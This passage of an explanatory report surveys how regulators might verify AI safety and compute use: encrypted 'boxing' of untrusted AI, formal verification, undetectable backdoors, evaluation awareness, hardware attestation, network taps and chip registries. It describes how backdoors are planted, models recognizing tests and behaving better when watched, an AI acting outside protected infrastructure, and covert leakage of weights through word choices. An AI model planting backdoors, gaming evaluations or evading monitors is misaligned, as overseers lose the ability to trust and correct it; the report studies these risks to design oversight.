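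Protected hardware takes far less computation than either method, and it could run the kind of confidential audits OpenMined is developing. However, *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that current protected hardware is typically unsuitable for the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes. If a model fits and the regulator is willing to trust the chip, protected hardware is probably the better choice for most audits. Homomorphic encryption makes more sense for a small number of short questions that are too sensitive to entrust to any chip in the company's building.

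### Decrypting an AI only if it is safe

The most ambitious use of homomorphic encryption would apply it to the AI itself. Paul Christiano proposed this in a December 2010 post titled "Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI", which *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016) cites. An untrusted AI would run entirely under encryption, so nobody could read its output or be manipulated by it. It would have to produce a second AI and evidence that the second AI was safe. A checking program, also running under encryption, would examine the evidence, and people would decrypt the result only if it passed.

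The checker can enforce this condition by multiplication. It produces an encrypted 1 if the AI passes and an encrypted 0 if it fails, and the server multiplies the AI's output by that number. If the AI fails, the key's owner would decrypt only zeros. But the same key would also decrypt the original output, so the scheme still depends on the owner choosing not to do that. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) notes that an operator with the key can choose when to decrypt. Christiano suggested destroying the key and replacing it with something that could decrypt only approved outputs, but thought this was probably impossible with ordinary computers.

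For a regulator, this would be stronger than any audit, because an AI that failed the check would never exist in usable form. But it would work only if the developer trained the AI under encryption from the start, since otherwise a readable copy would already exist. It also assumes a checker that can recognize a safe AI and that the AI cannot fool.

A critique posted in 2026 argues that the computational overhead of homomorphic encryption rules the idea out. It puts the overhead at 1,000 to 1,000,000 times and estimates that running time grows as λ⁴ · 2ᴸ, where λ is the security level, typically 128, and *L* is the number of operations that must run in sequence.

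The measured times contradict this formula. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers, so even with only ten sequential multiplications per layer, *L* would be 320. 2³²⁰ is about 2 × 10⁹⁶, far more operations than any computer could perform, yet TurboFHE runs the model in 94.5 seconds.

In the toy scheme, each time the server squares a ciphertext, the number of digits in the remainder roughly doubles. Without bootstrapping, the key length would have to double each time too, so it would grow exponentially with the number of squarings. Bootstrapping refreshes a ciphertext by returning its noise to a fixed level. If a ciphertext can survive *k* multiplications between refreshes, a chain of *L* multiplications needs about *L*/*k* refreshes, so a network with twice as many layers takes about twice as long. Köstler and Guimarães trace an even stronger result to 2012, when researchers showed that the overhead need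 grow only as a power of a logarithm.

The critique's range for the overhead is more accurate, since the measured figures of 3,000 and 12,000 both fall within it, near the lower end. At an overhead of 3,000, a $100 million training run would cost $300 billion. Training under encryption would probably also be harder than inference because it needs the backward pass as well. According to the critique, an overhead of 10 to 100 is conceivable after several breakthroughs. The same run would still cost $1 billion to $10 billion, and a developer would have little reason to pay that unless the law required it.

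The critique also warns that whoever held the key would have enormous power. One remedy is to split the key among several governments or institutions, so that a minimum number of them must agree before anyone can decrypt. The critique estimates that multi-party computation would multiply the resources needed by another 100 or more, but that estimate is for running the whole calculation jointly. Splitting only the key, and leaving the calculation to one operator, should take far fewer resources. A large enough group of key holders could still agree to decrypt an AI that had failed the check.

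## Which safety properties escape cryptographic proof?

Decrypting an AI only if it is safe would require a program that can recognize safety, and nobody has one. The lack of such a program also limits ordinary proofs about AI systems, because a cryptographic proof can show only that a particular computation gave a particular result. Many of the claims that matter most to a regulator do not reduce to a computation anyone can run.

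| Claim | What stands in the way | What a company could prove instead |
|---|---|---|
| The model does not cause harm | Nobody has agreed on a formula for harm | The model met a measurable standard |
| No prompt can make the model help build a weapon | There are too many prompts to check | The model refused on a sample of prompts |
| A molecule the model designed is not toxic | The answer depends on an experiment | A named laboratory signed the test result |
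| The model behaves in use as it did in the test | The model may recognize the test | The same weights ran in both |

### Harm has no agreed formula

No computation on a model's weights, prompt and answer can settle whether the model caused harm, because they don't show who reads the answer, what else the reader knows or what the reader does next. The same paragraph on how to grow a bacterium may help a student pass an exam or help an attacker make a weapon. People also disagree about what counts as harmful. A detailed report of a software flaw is useful both to those who repair the software and to those who attack it, and two reasonable regulators could set different limits on such reports.

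Cryptographically proving a measurable substitute for a safety property, such as the share of fraud requests that a chatbot refuses, does not make the substitute a better measure of that property. A model could achieve a high refusal rate by refusing blunt requests while still helping users who split the fraud into innocent-looking steps. Cryptography is better suited to rules about which model answered or how a company trained it.

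### Checking every possible input

Some safety rules are exact but cover more cases than anyone could test. Formal verification means trying to prove that a network obeys a rule for every input in a stated range. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed why this is hard even for simple networks.

A ReLU node leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. If a verifier knows which of the two each node in a ReLU network does, the network becomes a linear function that standard methods can check quickly. But a network with *n* nodes has up to 2ⁿ combinations to consider, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 nodes.

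Katz and colleagues also proved that the problem is NP-complete, by building networks that encode logic puzzles. Solving one of these puzzles means setting a list of variables to true or false so that every condition on a long list holds. The network takes the variables as inputs and counts the conditions they satisfy, so its output can reach the full count exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, and most computer scientists believe that no method can do that.

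Proving a rule about a neural network can be easier than in the worst case. Katz and colleagues' program could ignore many of the nodes, and it proved several rules for a prototype system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. The system consists of 45 networks with 300 nodes each. One rule was that a network must advise a strong right turn if another aircraft is near and approaching from the left. The inputs are physical quantities such as distance and speed, so engineers can state exactly which situations the rule covers.

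Newer tools mostly avoid the separate cases by calculating a range for each value in the network. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives an example of how this can lose precision. Let *x*₁ and *x*₂ lie between −1 and 1. One layer computes *x*₁ + *x*₂ and *x*₁ − *x*₂, and the next layer adds the two results. The total is 2*x*₁, which lies between −2 and 2. A tool that tracks only ranges calculates a range of −2 to 2 for each of the two results, and adding these gives a range of −4 to 4 for the total. If the rule requires a total below 3, the network complies but the tool cannot confirm this. Better methods also track how the values depend on one another, which takes more memory. A tool can also split the inputs into smaller regions until the answer is clear, but the number of regions can grow exponentially.

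*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), a report on an annual contest for these tools, lists networks of up to 138 million parameters. The largest is an image classifier, and the task is to show that small changes to an image's pixels do not change its label. A network's inclusion in the contest does not mean that any tool solved it. The networks in the contest's dedicated vision-transformer benchmark, which share the basic design of language models, have only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters each. Llama 4 Maverick has more than five million times as many. The benchmark's designers deliberately made its networks shallow and narrow, and the networks classify only about 60 percent of images correctly.

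Verification methods improved in 2026 but remain far from this scale. Vorobyov and Ilyushin spread the work over two chips, cut peak memory by more than a third on wide networks, and obtained a complete proof for an image classifier from an earlier contest. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) introduced a better way to handle softmax, which makes transformers hard to verify because it ties all the tokens together. In one test on a model that tells handwritten zeros from ones, this raised the share of images with a guarantee from 20 to 78 percent. For all ten digits, with pixel changes of the same size, the share rose only from 0.1 to 1.2 percent.

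The number of possible prompts also makes language models hard to verify. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token prompts. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only query the model may have to try every one. Verification becomes practical when the prompts have a compact formal description, such as a fixed pattern they all fit, but the set of prompts that ask for help with fraud has no such description. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) therefore aims to bound how often a model produces an unsafe output rather than prove that it never does.

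If researchers find a way to verify large models, a company could prove in zero knowledge that a verification program accepted its committed weights, much as FairZK proves the result of a fairness formula. But the proof cannot guarantee any property that the program itself could not verify.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A model can contain a backdoor, a hidden way to control its decisions, that an inspector cannot find even with full access to the weights. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, describe a bank that hires an outside company to train a model for loan decisions. The company builds in a backdoor and can then sell applicants a service that tells them which minor details to change, such as the last digits of the amount they request, so that the model approves the loan.

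The paper gives two kinds of construction. One works on any model and uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The altered model checks whether small details of the input form a valid signature. If they do, it gives the answer the attacker wants. Otherwise, it behaves exactly like the original. A tester would have to forge a signature to find a single input on which the two models differ. But this guarantee holds only against testers who query the model without examining its weights.

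The other kind of backdoor stays hidden even from someone who has the weights and the training data. The trainer follows the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers used in training. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can distinguish the resulting model from an honestly trained one. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved this for two simple types of model, one of them a network with a single hidden layer.

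Undetectable backdoors are a serious obstacle to certifying robustness, the property that small changes to an input never change a model's answer. Suppose an efficient program certifies robust models, and an attacker can plant an undetectable backdoor in one of them. The program must certify the backdoored version too, because otherwise it could be used to detect the backdoor. Yet in the backdoored version, every input has a small change that reverses the answer.

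A proved test score does not help detect backdoors, because their triggers almost never turn up in a random sample. A proof of training could help, but it would have to cover the random numbers as well as the data and the training steps. The auditor could supply these numbers, or several parties could generate them jointly so that no dishonest party controls the result. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' design does not prove that the initial weights were random, and this gap could hide a backdoor as well as extra computing. Even a complete proof would show only that the company followed its declared procedure. Frontier companies design their own procedures, so a regulator would also have to check that the procedure does not create a backdoor.

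*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) later extended these results to a class of deep networks. Even someone with unlimited computing power could barely tell the backdoored models from honestly trained ones. The backdoor lets the trainer find very different inputs that the model treats as nearly the same, which could help something dangerous pass as harmless. But the first layer has to be a fixed random matrix, and developers normally train that layer in language models.

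Attackers who can only poison the training data have less power. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considers backdoors that enter a model only through the labels on poisoned examples. If training can teach the model to recognize a trigger, a defender with as many labeled examples as the attacker used can repeat the training and learn the trigger too. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with this. The result is of limited use to a regulator, because the defender needs the weights and examples of the trigger, and a company that plants its own backdoor can write it directly into the weights.

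*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that a user can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it. Suppose the correct answers follow a rule *f* for which *f*(*x*) = *f*(*x* + *r*) − *f*(*r*). A user who wants *f*(*x*) can pick a random *r*, ask the model about *x* + *r* and *r*, and subtract the second answer from the first. Each question looks random on its own, so a trigger hidden in *x* never reaches the model. This kind of defense depends on mathematical structure in the correct answers, and the correct answers to requests for help with fraud have no such structure.

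### Checks that need a person or an experiment

A computation may also depend on facts that no computer can work out. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) gives two examples. An employer may want to know whether an AI's assessment that a worker is fit to work at heights is correct, without seeing the worker's medical records. A drug company may want evidence that an AI-designed molecule passes its laboratory tests, while the seller keeps the molecule's structure secret. The paper calls the physician or laboratory that supplies such facts an oracle, meaning a source that the computation can query but not replace.

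Let *f* be the oracle, *x* the public claim and *w* the secret data. The prover wants to show that some *w* exists for which the check *D* accepts, written *D*ᶠ(*x*, *w*) = 1. Both the prover and the verifier can query the oracle. Chiesa and colleagues proved that for some checks, no protocol can convince the verifier while keeping *w* secret, even if the verifier spends much longer than the check itself takes.

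The proof uses a table of random zeros and ones. In the drug example, each row is a possible molecule, each column is a test, and a zero means the molecule passes that test. The prover claims to know a row that contains only zeros. With 20 tests and 2²⁰ (about a million) molecules, each row has roughly a one in a million chance of being all zeros, so about 37 percent of such tables have no all-zero row.

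If the table has no all-zero row, a dishonest prover can pick a row at random, pretend that it contains only zeros, and otherwise follow the honest protocol. The prover would send the same messages for a table in which that row really is all zeros and every other row is unchanged. A verifier who never looks at the row sees the same evidence in both cases, so she must reach the same decision. But the protocol must reject the false claim to be sound and accept the true one to be complete. She therefore has to look at the row, and to do that she must know which molecule it stands for.

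Adding a second AI does not solve the problem. In debate, a proposed method of supervising advanced AI, two systems argue opposite sides before a judge. If both systems know the secret, a dishonest one can reveal it to the judge. If only one knows it, the opponent and the judge can act together as the verifier, and the same argument applies.

The obstacle disappears if the oracle signs its answers. For each question *q*, the laboratory returns an answer *a* and a signature on the pair (*q*, *a*). The prover keeps this record secret and proves in zero knowledge that it has some *w* and a record for which the check accepts and every signature is valid. The verifier needs only the laboratory's public key and never has to query the laboratory. Chiesa and colleagues proved that this works for every check of this kind, given a standard type of hash function, and that verification is fast.

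This gives regulators a way to include expert judgment in a proof. Suppose an approved biologist reads a model's answers to questions about pathogens and signs a verdict on each. The company could then prove that the committed model produced those answers and that the signed verdicts meet the standard, without showing the regulator the answers or the weights. The regulator would have to trust the biologist to give honest verdicts and guard her signing key, and the company would have to let her read the answers.

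In the theorem, an oracle always gives the same answer to the same question, but people do not. A company could consult ten experts and use only the most favorable verdicts, and its proof would still be valid. To prevent this, the rule would have to fix the questions and the experts in advance and count a missing verdict as a failure. Even then, as with an AI grader, a valid proof would not guarantee that the verdicts were correct.

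### Models that recognize the test

A certified model may not behave the same way outside the test. In its system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic withheld full results from scenarios that tempted the model to commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame someone. The model had often said it was in a test, so Anthropic did not trust the results to represent its behavior in real situations. Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025) reports that Apollo Research, an outside tester, could not rule out that Claude Sonnet 4.5's low rate of deception was partly due to its awareness of being tested.

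Models do not always reveal their awareness that they may be in a test. For its April 2026 system card on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic looked for signs of this awareness in the model's internal activations as well as its words. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the card, reports that in about 29 percent of transcripts from the main behavioral tests, the model considered that it might be in a test without saying so. Of all turns, 6.5 percent showed awareness only in the activations, and 1.1 percent showed it in words. Anthropic considered the overall rate low enough that, together with other evidence, it had a reasonably comprehensive picture of the model's behavior.

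OpenAI uses "metagaming" to mean a model's reasoning about grading or oversight outside the task it was given. It considers metagaming harmless in itself, but warns that signs of it may disappear from a model's written reasoning as training continues. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings and should be considered alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

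This evidence shows why a proved score cannot establish whether the models behave worse when they think nobody is testing them, though it does not show that they do. Suppose a model would normally fail 5 percent of the time, but it recognizes nine tests in ten and behaves perfectly on those. Its measured failure rate will be 0.5 percent, and asking more questions will only make the auditor more confident in the wrong figure. Every proof will still be valid, because the same weights run in the test and in use.

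An auditor can reduce the problem by sampling answers to real customers, as OATH does, or by hiding test questions among ordinary requests. This works less well for rare and dangerous requests, which a sample of real traffic may not contain. A proof of inference already covers the model's activations, so a company could also prove, for instance, that an agreed detector found signs of test awareness in them in fewer than 1 percent of cases. But the detector would have the same weaknesses as a grading model.

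### Should dangerous systems have to prove they are safe?

Some researchers want to prove much more than test scores. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that mathematical proof is the only way to be sure of controlling advanced AI. No system, however intelligent, can prove something false or do what is provably impossible. Proofs can be very hard to find but are easy to check, and one widely used checker is only 300 lines of code. People could therefore let an untrusted AI write a program and a proof that it meets their requirements. Secure hardware would then refuse to run any program that lacked a valid proof.

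Critics object that nobody can define a safe state of the world precisely enough to prove anything about it. Tegmark and Omohundro would have people write the requirements, with help from AI, and start with ones that are fairly simple to state formally, such as that nobody can enter a computer system without valid credentials. This is a good reply for computer security, but they also want laboratory machines to refuse to make DNA without a proof that it is safe. Whether DNA is safe depends on how it would act in a living body, so a proof of its safety could be no better than the biological model behind it.

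Another objection is that neural networks are too complicated to verify. Tegmark and Omohundro largely agree, but they expect AI to extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code with a proof attached, so the powerful systems people deploy will generally not be neural networks. Three years later, the leading AI systems are still neural networks, so this reply depends on a conversion that nobody has shown to work at their scale. The expectation that AI would help write proofs has held up better, since Claude helped write FlashProve's Lean code.

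Critics also point out that an AI could act outside the protected infrastructure, such as by building its own hardware in a hidden place. Omohundro has conceded that this problem could be huge. His long-term designs require all AI systems to run on a single proven infrastructure, and he considers the period before that the most dangerous. He has described his main aim as protecting software, cryptography and hardware against attacks by AI, rather than proving that a brain-like system always acts safely. This narrower aim is more convincing than the paper's goal of systems that provably never lie or invent bioweapons, because engineers can state most of its requirements exactly.

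### When the proof itself is wrong

Even a precise and suitable predicate does not protect against a faulty program, such as the version of zkLLM that accepted changed weights. Formal verification tools can also make mistakes. The 2025 contest awarded 10 points for a correct answer and deducted 150 for an incorrect one, and it included a benchmark to test whether the tools' results are sound.

Sometimes a correct proof applies to a slightly different system from the one in use. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi state their guarantees for exact real numbers, but most of their experiments used ordinary floating-point arithmetic, which rounds. The mismatch is larger in one of the contest's benchmarks, which is based on a database tool that uses a switch to choose between several small networks. The verification tools could not easily handle the switch, so the benchmark's designers trained one larger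 network to do the whole job. A proof about that network does not apply to the original tool. The router in a mixture-of-experts model is a similar switch, so regulators should ask whether a proof covers the system in use or a simplified version.

The cryptography could also fail, because it relies on the unproven belief that certain problems are hard. AI systems have begun to test such beliefs. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack on HAWK, a candidate US standard for quantum-resistant digital signatures. The attack effectively halves HAWK's key strength, so a key that should take 2¹²⁸ steps to break would take about 2⁶⁴. HAWK had survived two years of expert review, but the model found the attack in 60 hours, at a usage cost of about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew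 the scheme the next day.

Nobody had deployed HAWK, and most proofs of inference rely on other problems, involving hash functions or elliptic curves. In the same month, Bogdanov and colleagues wrote that neural networks had not broken any standardized cryptographic method and were not expected to. HAWK was only a candidate for standardization, so the attack doesn't contradict their claim about past results, but it makes their expectation harder to rely on. It also makes years of expert review weaker evidence that a method is secure.

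A break in the cryptography could harm both the regulator and companies. If it affected soundness, companies could produce valid-looking proofs of false claims, and the regulator would have to reject new proofs until it had a replacement. Older proofs would still count if the regulator could show that it had received them before anyone knew of the attack. If the break affected secrecy, anyone who had kept old proofs could try to extract information about the weights from them. Some commitments and proofs hide their contents even from an attacker with unlimited computing power, so companies have good reason to choose these for models whose weights must stay secret for years.

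## What evidence must come from hardware, recomputation or inspection?

A company could prove that every answer its customers receive comes from the approved model and still run an unapproved model on other chips. Baker and colleagues, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, therefore split verification into two parts. The regulator has to check that the activity a company declares complies with the rules and that the company has not left anything out. Undeclared work could run in a data center the regulator knows about or in a hidden one.

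Zero-knowledge proofs help only with declared activity, because each proof concerns data the company has committed to. The claim that a company has trained no other model covers every chip it can use, including those it has not mentioned. To check that claim, the regulator needs an independent count of the chips and of the work they did, so that it can subtract the declared work.

Even a small gap in this count can matter. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision commonly used in training, and large training runs achieve roughly 40 percent of that. At this rate, 10,000 undeclared H100s would reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about a month, and 1,000 would reach it in about ten months.

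### Hardware attestation

Nvidia fuses a secret key into each H100 chip at the factory. When the chip starts, it checks that Nvidia has signed its firmware, the low-level software that controls it. It can then sign reports on what it is running. A company could use these reports to show that a specific safety test ran on a model with a specific fingerprint and gave the reported score. *PAL*M* (2026) extends this to large datasets, with a type of hash that the hardware can update one record at a time, in any order.

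Attestation takes little computation, but it needs more research before regulators can rely on it for AI chips, according to Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which rates the readiness of 20 mechanisms. In April 2026, Ansari reported that the protected mode on Nvidia's AI chips did not yet cover jobs spread over several chips, while frontier training uses thousands. Cryptographic methods can also be broken, as HAWK was on paper. If someone breaks a method built into a chip, the owner may have to replace the chip.

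Researchers have broken protected hardware through physical attacks, and chipmakers generally exclude such attacks from their guarantees. This is reasonable for a cloud customer who mainly fears hackers, but a company under supervision may have years to attack its own machine. A regulator that relied on attestation would therefore also need seals, cameras or inspections.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes training large models inside protected hardware as impractical. It proposes instead that the company fine-tune its model on ordinary chips at full speed and record commitments along the way. A protected area in an ordinary processor would then recompute a sample of the work.

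### Recomputing a sample of answers

Recomputation is the most direct way to check an answer, but rounding makes it difficult. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it starts from the left, each small number is rounded away and the total is 1.00. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01. AI chips do not always add numbers in the same order, so the same computation can give slightly different results, and verifiers have had to accept near matches.

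Cankaya (2026) showed in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* that most of these differences are predictable. Repeated runs agreed to the last bit when the chip type, weights, software, division of the model among chips and number of requests in the batch stayed the same. Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, so the company has to record one extra number per step. The exceptions were some models with integer weights, whose software added numbers in whatever order they arrived.

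Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the rounding of several Nvidia chips on an ordinary processor. In a test on one part of a 4-billion-parameter model, it matched all 71 million intermediate values. A regulator could therefore check answers without owning the same chips as the company.

Exact recomputation can reveal some hidden work. If a company adds undeclared requests to a batch, the larger batch size often changes the rounding of the declared answers. However, some neighboring batch sizes give identical results, and newer software, such as DeepSeek's, removes the effect. Cankaya suggests that rules could require companies to use software that leaves such traces.

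Checking a sample takes little computing power. For a model with 100 billion active parameters, Cankaya estimates that recomputing 3,200 requests a day would require the raw arithmetic capacity of about three server processors, or at least ten times that if the program has to imitate a chip's rounding. If the company misreported one request in 1,000 at random, a sample of 3,200 would include at least one false record 96 percent of the time.

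However, the estimate assumes 50 batches of 64 requests each. If the company misreported one whole batch in 1,000, the regulator would have only about a 5 percent chance of sampling a false one. The regulator should instead pick each request from a different batch. Cankaya's results suggest this would work, since the content of the other requests in a batch never affected the answer.

The main drawback of recomputation is that someone has to hold the weights and the customers' prompts during the check. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues propose running the checks in a data center that both sides have inspected and that would release only the results. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* describes a system in which several providers run the same computation and a referee settles any disagreement. This works if at least one provider is honest, but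 every provider needs the weights, so it suits open models better than secret ones.

Cankaya's program does not yet handle mixture-of-experts models, although repeated runs of several such models on real chips matched each other. The program also covers only inference, and training is harder to repeat exactly.

### Recording what leaves a data center

Recomputation can confirm the answers in a company's records, but it cannot show that the records are complete. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose checking completeness by placing network taps on every cable between a data center and the outside world.

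1. The taps hash all the traffic in both directions and send only the hashes to the regulator. The company stores the traffic.
2. The regulator later picks some of the hashes at random.
3. The company delivers the matching traffic to a secure facility, which checks it against the hashes.
4. The facility reruns the declared model on the incoming requests and compares the results with the outgoing answers.

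If the declared work cannot explain some of the outgoing traffic, the regulator has evidence of undeclared work.

The design does not require either side to trust the other's equipment. An optical splitter gives the company a copy of everything the taps send to the regulator, so the company can confirm that only hashes leave the building. The company could hide messages in arbitrary details of the traffic, such as connection numbers or packet timing, so the device sends packets on a fixed schedule and overwrites arbitrary numbers with random ones. Each side commits to a random number before either reveals its own, and the device combines the two, so neither side controls the result.

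A company could hide secret data better in the model's answers, by encoding it in the choice between equally plausible words. If the regulator accepts near matches, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token could leak. At that rate, 200,000 chips each producing 2,000 tokens per second could leak 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Exact recomputation would prevent most of this leakage, so taps work much better when combined with it.

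A company could also send signals by faking hardware failures. This would carry only about a kilobit a day, roughly the length of a text message. That is far too slow to steal a model but might be enough to report the result of a secret experiment.

Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months, with parts costing less than labor. Nobody has yet tested the full design in hardware. Their software simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical data-center link carries 100 gigabits per second, although other researchers have built similar traffic filters that run at that speed. The taps also have to be the only way for data to leave the building, which means guarding against hidden radio links and signals sent through power lines. Even then, they would not stop a company from doing undeclared work and using the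 results inside the same building.

### Power meters and other sensors

A power meter gives the regulator a rough estimate of total computation that does not depend on the company's records. In the scheme Baker and colleagues describe, the regulator uses power measurements to estimate how much computation the chips could have done, then compares this with the declared work. The hard part is knowing how efficiently the declared program should run, because a company could claim that its software wastes half the chips' capacity and use that half for something else.

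Small errors also matter at large sites. In a 100-megawatt data center, an error of 5 percent would leave 5 megawatts unexplained. That is enough to power about 5,000 H100s, which could perform 10²⁵ operations in two months.

Sensors can also help identify the type of work. Ansari cites programs that recognized AI training with 95 percent accuracy from data such as power use and network traffic. But those tests took place in cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically tested the programs against a company that disguises its work. Ansari also found no published figures on how often power monitoring raises a false alarm. Sensor readings are therefore a good reason to send an inspector but weak grounds for a penalty.

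### Chips with a built-in supervisor

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) would place a second processor next to each AI chip to check how the company uses the chip. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, call this second processor the guarantee processor. In their strongest design, all data entering or leaving the AI chip pass through it. A sealed enclosure around both would show signs of any tampering. In stricter versions, tampering would permanently disable the chip.

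The guarantee processors could count operations across many chips, including those used for undeclared work, and stop a training run at a legal limit. Their design would be public so outsiders could look for backdoors. The processors would accept a new rule only if enough of the parties named in advance approved it.

Petrie and Aarne suggest that added costs of 1 to 2 percent would be acceptable in ordinary use, and 5 percent if regulations required the hardware. These are targets, since nobody has built the full system. They estimate that chips with FlexHEG built in would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace other chips in frontier development after manufacturers start work. Parts added to existing chips, such as a modified network card, could arrive sooner but would be easier to bypass. Ansari still considered the technology to be at the research stage in April 2026, so the original goal of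 large-scale use by 2027 now looks out of reach.

A chip that can enforce rules also gives power to whoever sets them. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. This would limit abuse, but it could delay a response to a real violation.

### Finding undeclared chips

None of these devices helps with a chip the regulator does not know about. A registry could keep new chips from going untracked by recording the owner and location of each one from the factory onward. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, consider this feasible because few companies make the parts. TSMC manufactures almost all of the most advanced processors, and only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. If every new chip were registered, the regulator would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the registry began.

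The registry could check locations by timing signals. A trusted server sends a chip a challenge that only that chip can answer and measures how long the reply takes. A signal can travel at most 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less proves the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometers away. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

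Existing chips are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data from the research group Epoch AI, which linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed about 1.1 million of the others to China and 3.4 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. The buildings that house the chips are even harder to find. Epoch AI's catalog of large data centers accounts for only 15 percent of the chips, although the group did not try to cover smaller sites.

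Satellites can find the biggest data centers. A data center with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts, and its cooling equipment looks unusual for a building of that size. One image classifier found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below that size. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-meter container. A company could therefore reach 10²⁵ operations within a year at a site that satellites would probably miss. If the owner hides the site, Koopmanschap and Barten think even a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s could escape notice.

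Company records and staff may reveal violations that satellites miss. A national regulator could demand sales records from chip sellers and billing records from cloud companies, which already track who uses which chips and for how long. Baker and colleagues also recommend whistleblower programs and staff interviews. Neither needs new technology, but their success depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal those people are. A small secret site needs fewer people, so a whistleblower is less likely.

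Inspectors can also visit sites now to count chips, compare their serial numbers with a registry and look for cables that bypass a tap. This takes a lot of labor, and an inspector who visits twice a year cannot see what the chips do between visits.

| Route | Who or what the regulator must trust | What the company reveals | Overhead | Usable at frontier scale today? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof | The cryptography and the verifier program | The claim and any public inputs and outputs | About 72 to 94 times for the text proved | Only for short samples of inference |
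| Hardware attestation | The chipmaker and anyone who can reach the machine | The software's identity and the result | Under 7 percent in one test on a small model | Not for the largest models |
| Recomputation | The records and the machine that reruns the work | Weights and sampled prompts, to the checking facility | Little for the company; dozens of processors for the checker | Possible for some inference, not yet for training |
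| Network taps | Its own device and the seal on the building | Hashes, plus sampled traffic to the checking facility | Equipment and storage; no measurements yet | No, nobody has built the full system |
| Power meters and sensors | The meters and whoever maintains them | Power use over time | Small | Yes, for rough checks |
| FlexHEG | The public design, its manufacture and the enclosure | Whether the chip followed the rule | Target of 1 to 5 percent | No |
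| Registry and inspection | Sales records and inspectors | Chip locations and site layout | Mostly staff time | Inspection yes, a full registry no |

### What should governments build first?

An essay from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, favors hardware. It calls zero-knowledge proofs "egregiously expensive" for AI and argues that, without hardware protection, people can cheaply undermine monitoring. It proposes a three-year public program of about $30 million to build a working prototype of FlexHEG, which industry would then develop further. The essay's author also worked on the FlexHEG reports.

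The objection that proofs take too much computation is weaker now that FlashProve can prove a sample of answers from a large model, but it still applies to a full training run. The argument about tampering is more convincing for counting operations than for proving answers, because a company can hide undeclared work by tampering with a counter, but it cannot get a false claim past a sound verifier by tampering with its prover.

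Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would start with cryptography rather than protected hardware, because a few vendors own the hardware designs and, they argue, rival governments cannot be expected to trust those vendors. They also estimate that custom verification chips would take six to ten years, compared with 36 months for their own proof of concept. The comparison is uneven because the longer estimate includes manufacturing the chips and installing them across whole data centers, while the shorter one ends with a demonstration. Their design also needs some hardware to record traffic between servers.

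A third group would begin with equipment that works alongside existing chips. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, combines network taps with recomputation in a facility cut off from all outside networks. It keeps zero-knowledge proofs as a second option in case they become the better choice. Harack and colleagues favor a similar combination of simple devices in data centers and a jointly inspected facility. They conclude that rules on data-center computing are not verifiable today but could be after about five years of serious effort, even on the pessimistic assumption that developers can train large models across many small sites.

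Taps and recomputation seem the best place to start, because they don't require a new generation of chips and the regulator can change its method of checking later. If proofs come to need little enough computation, a company could use them to explain the same recorded traffic without showing its weights to a checking facility. The recording devices should come first, because nobody can hash traffic that has already left the building.

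## How could a proof become a legal requirement?

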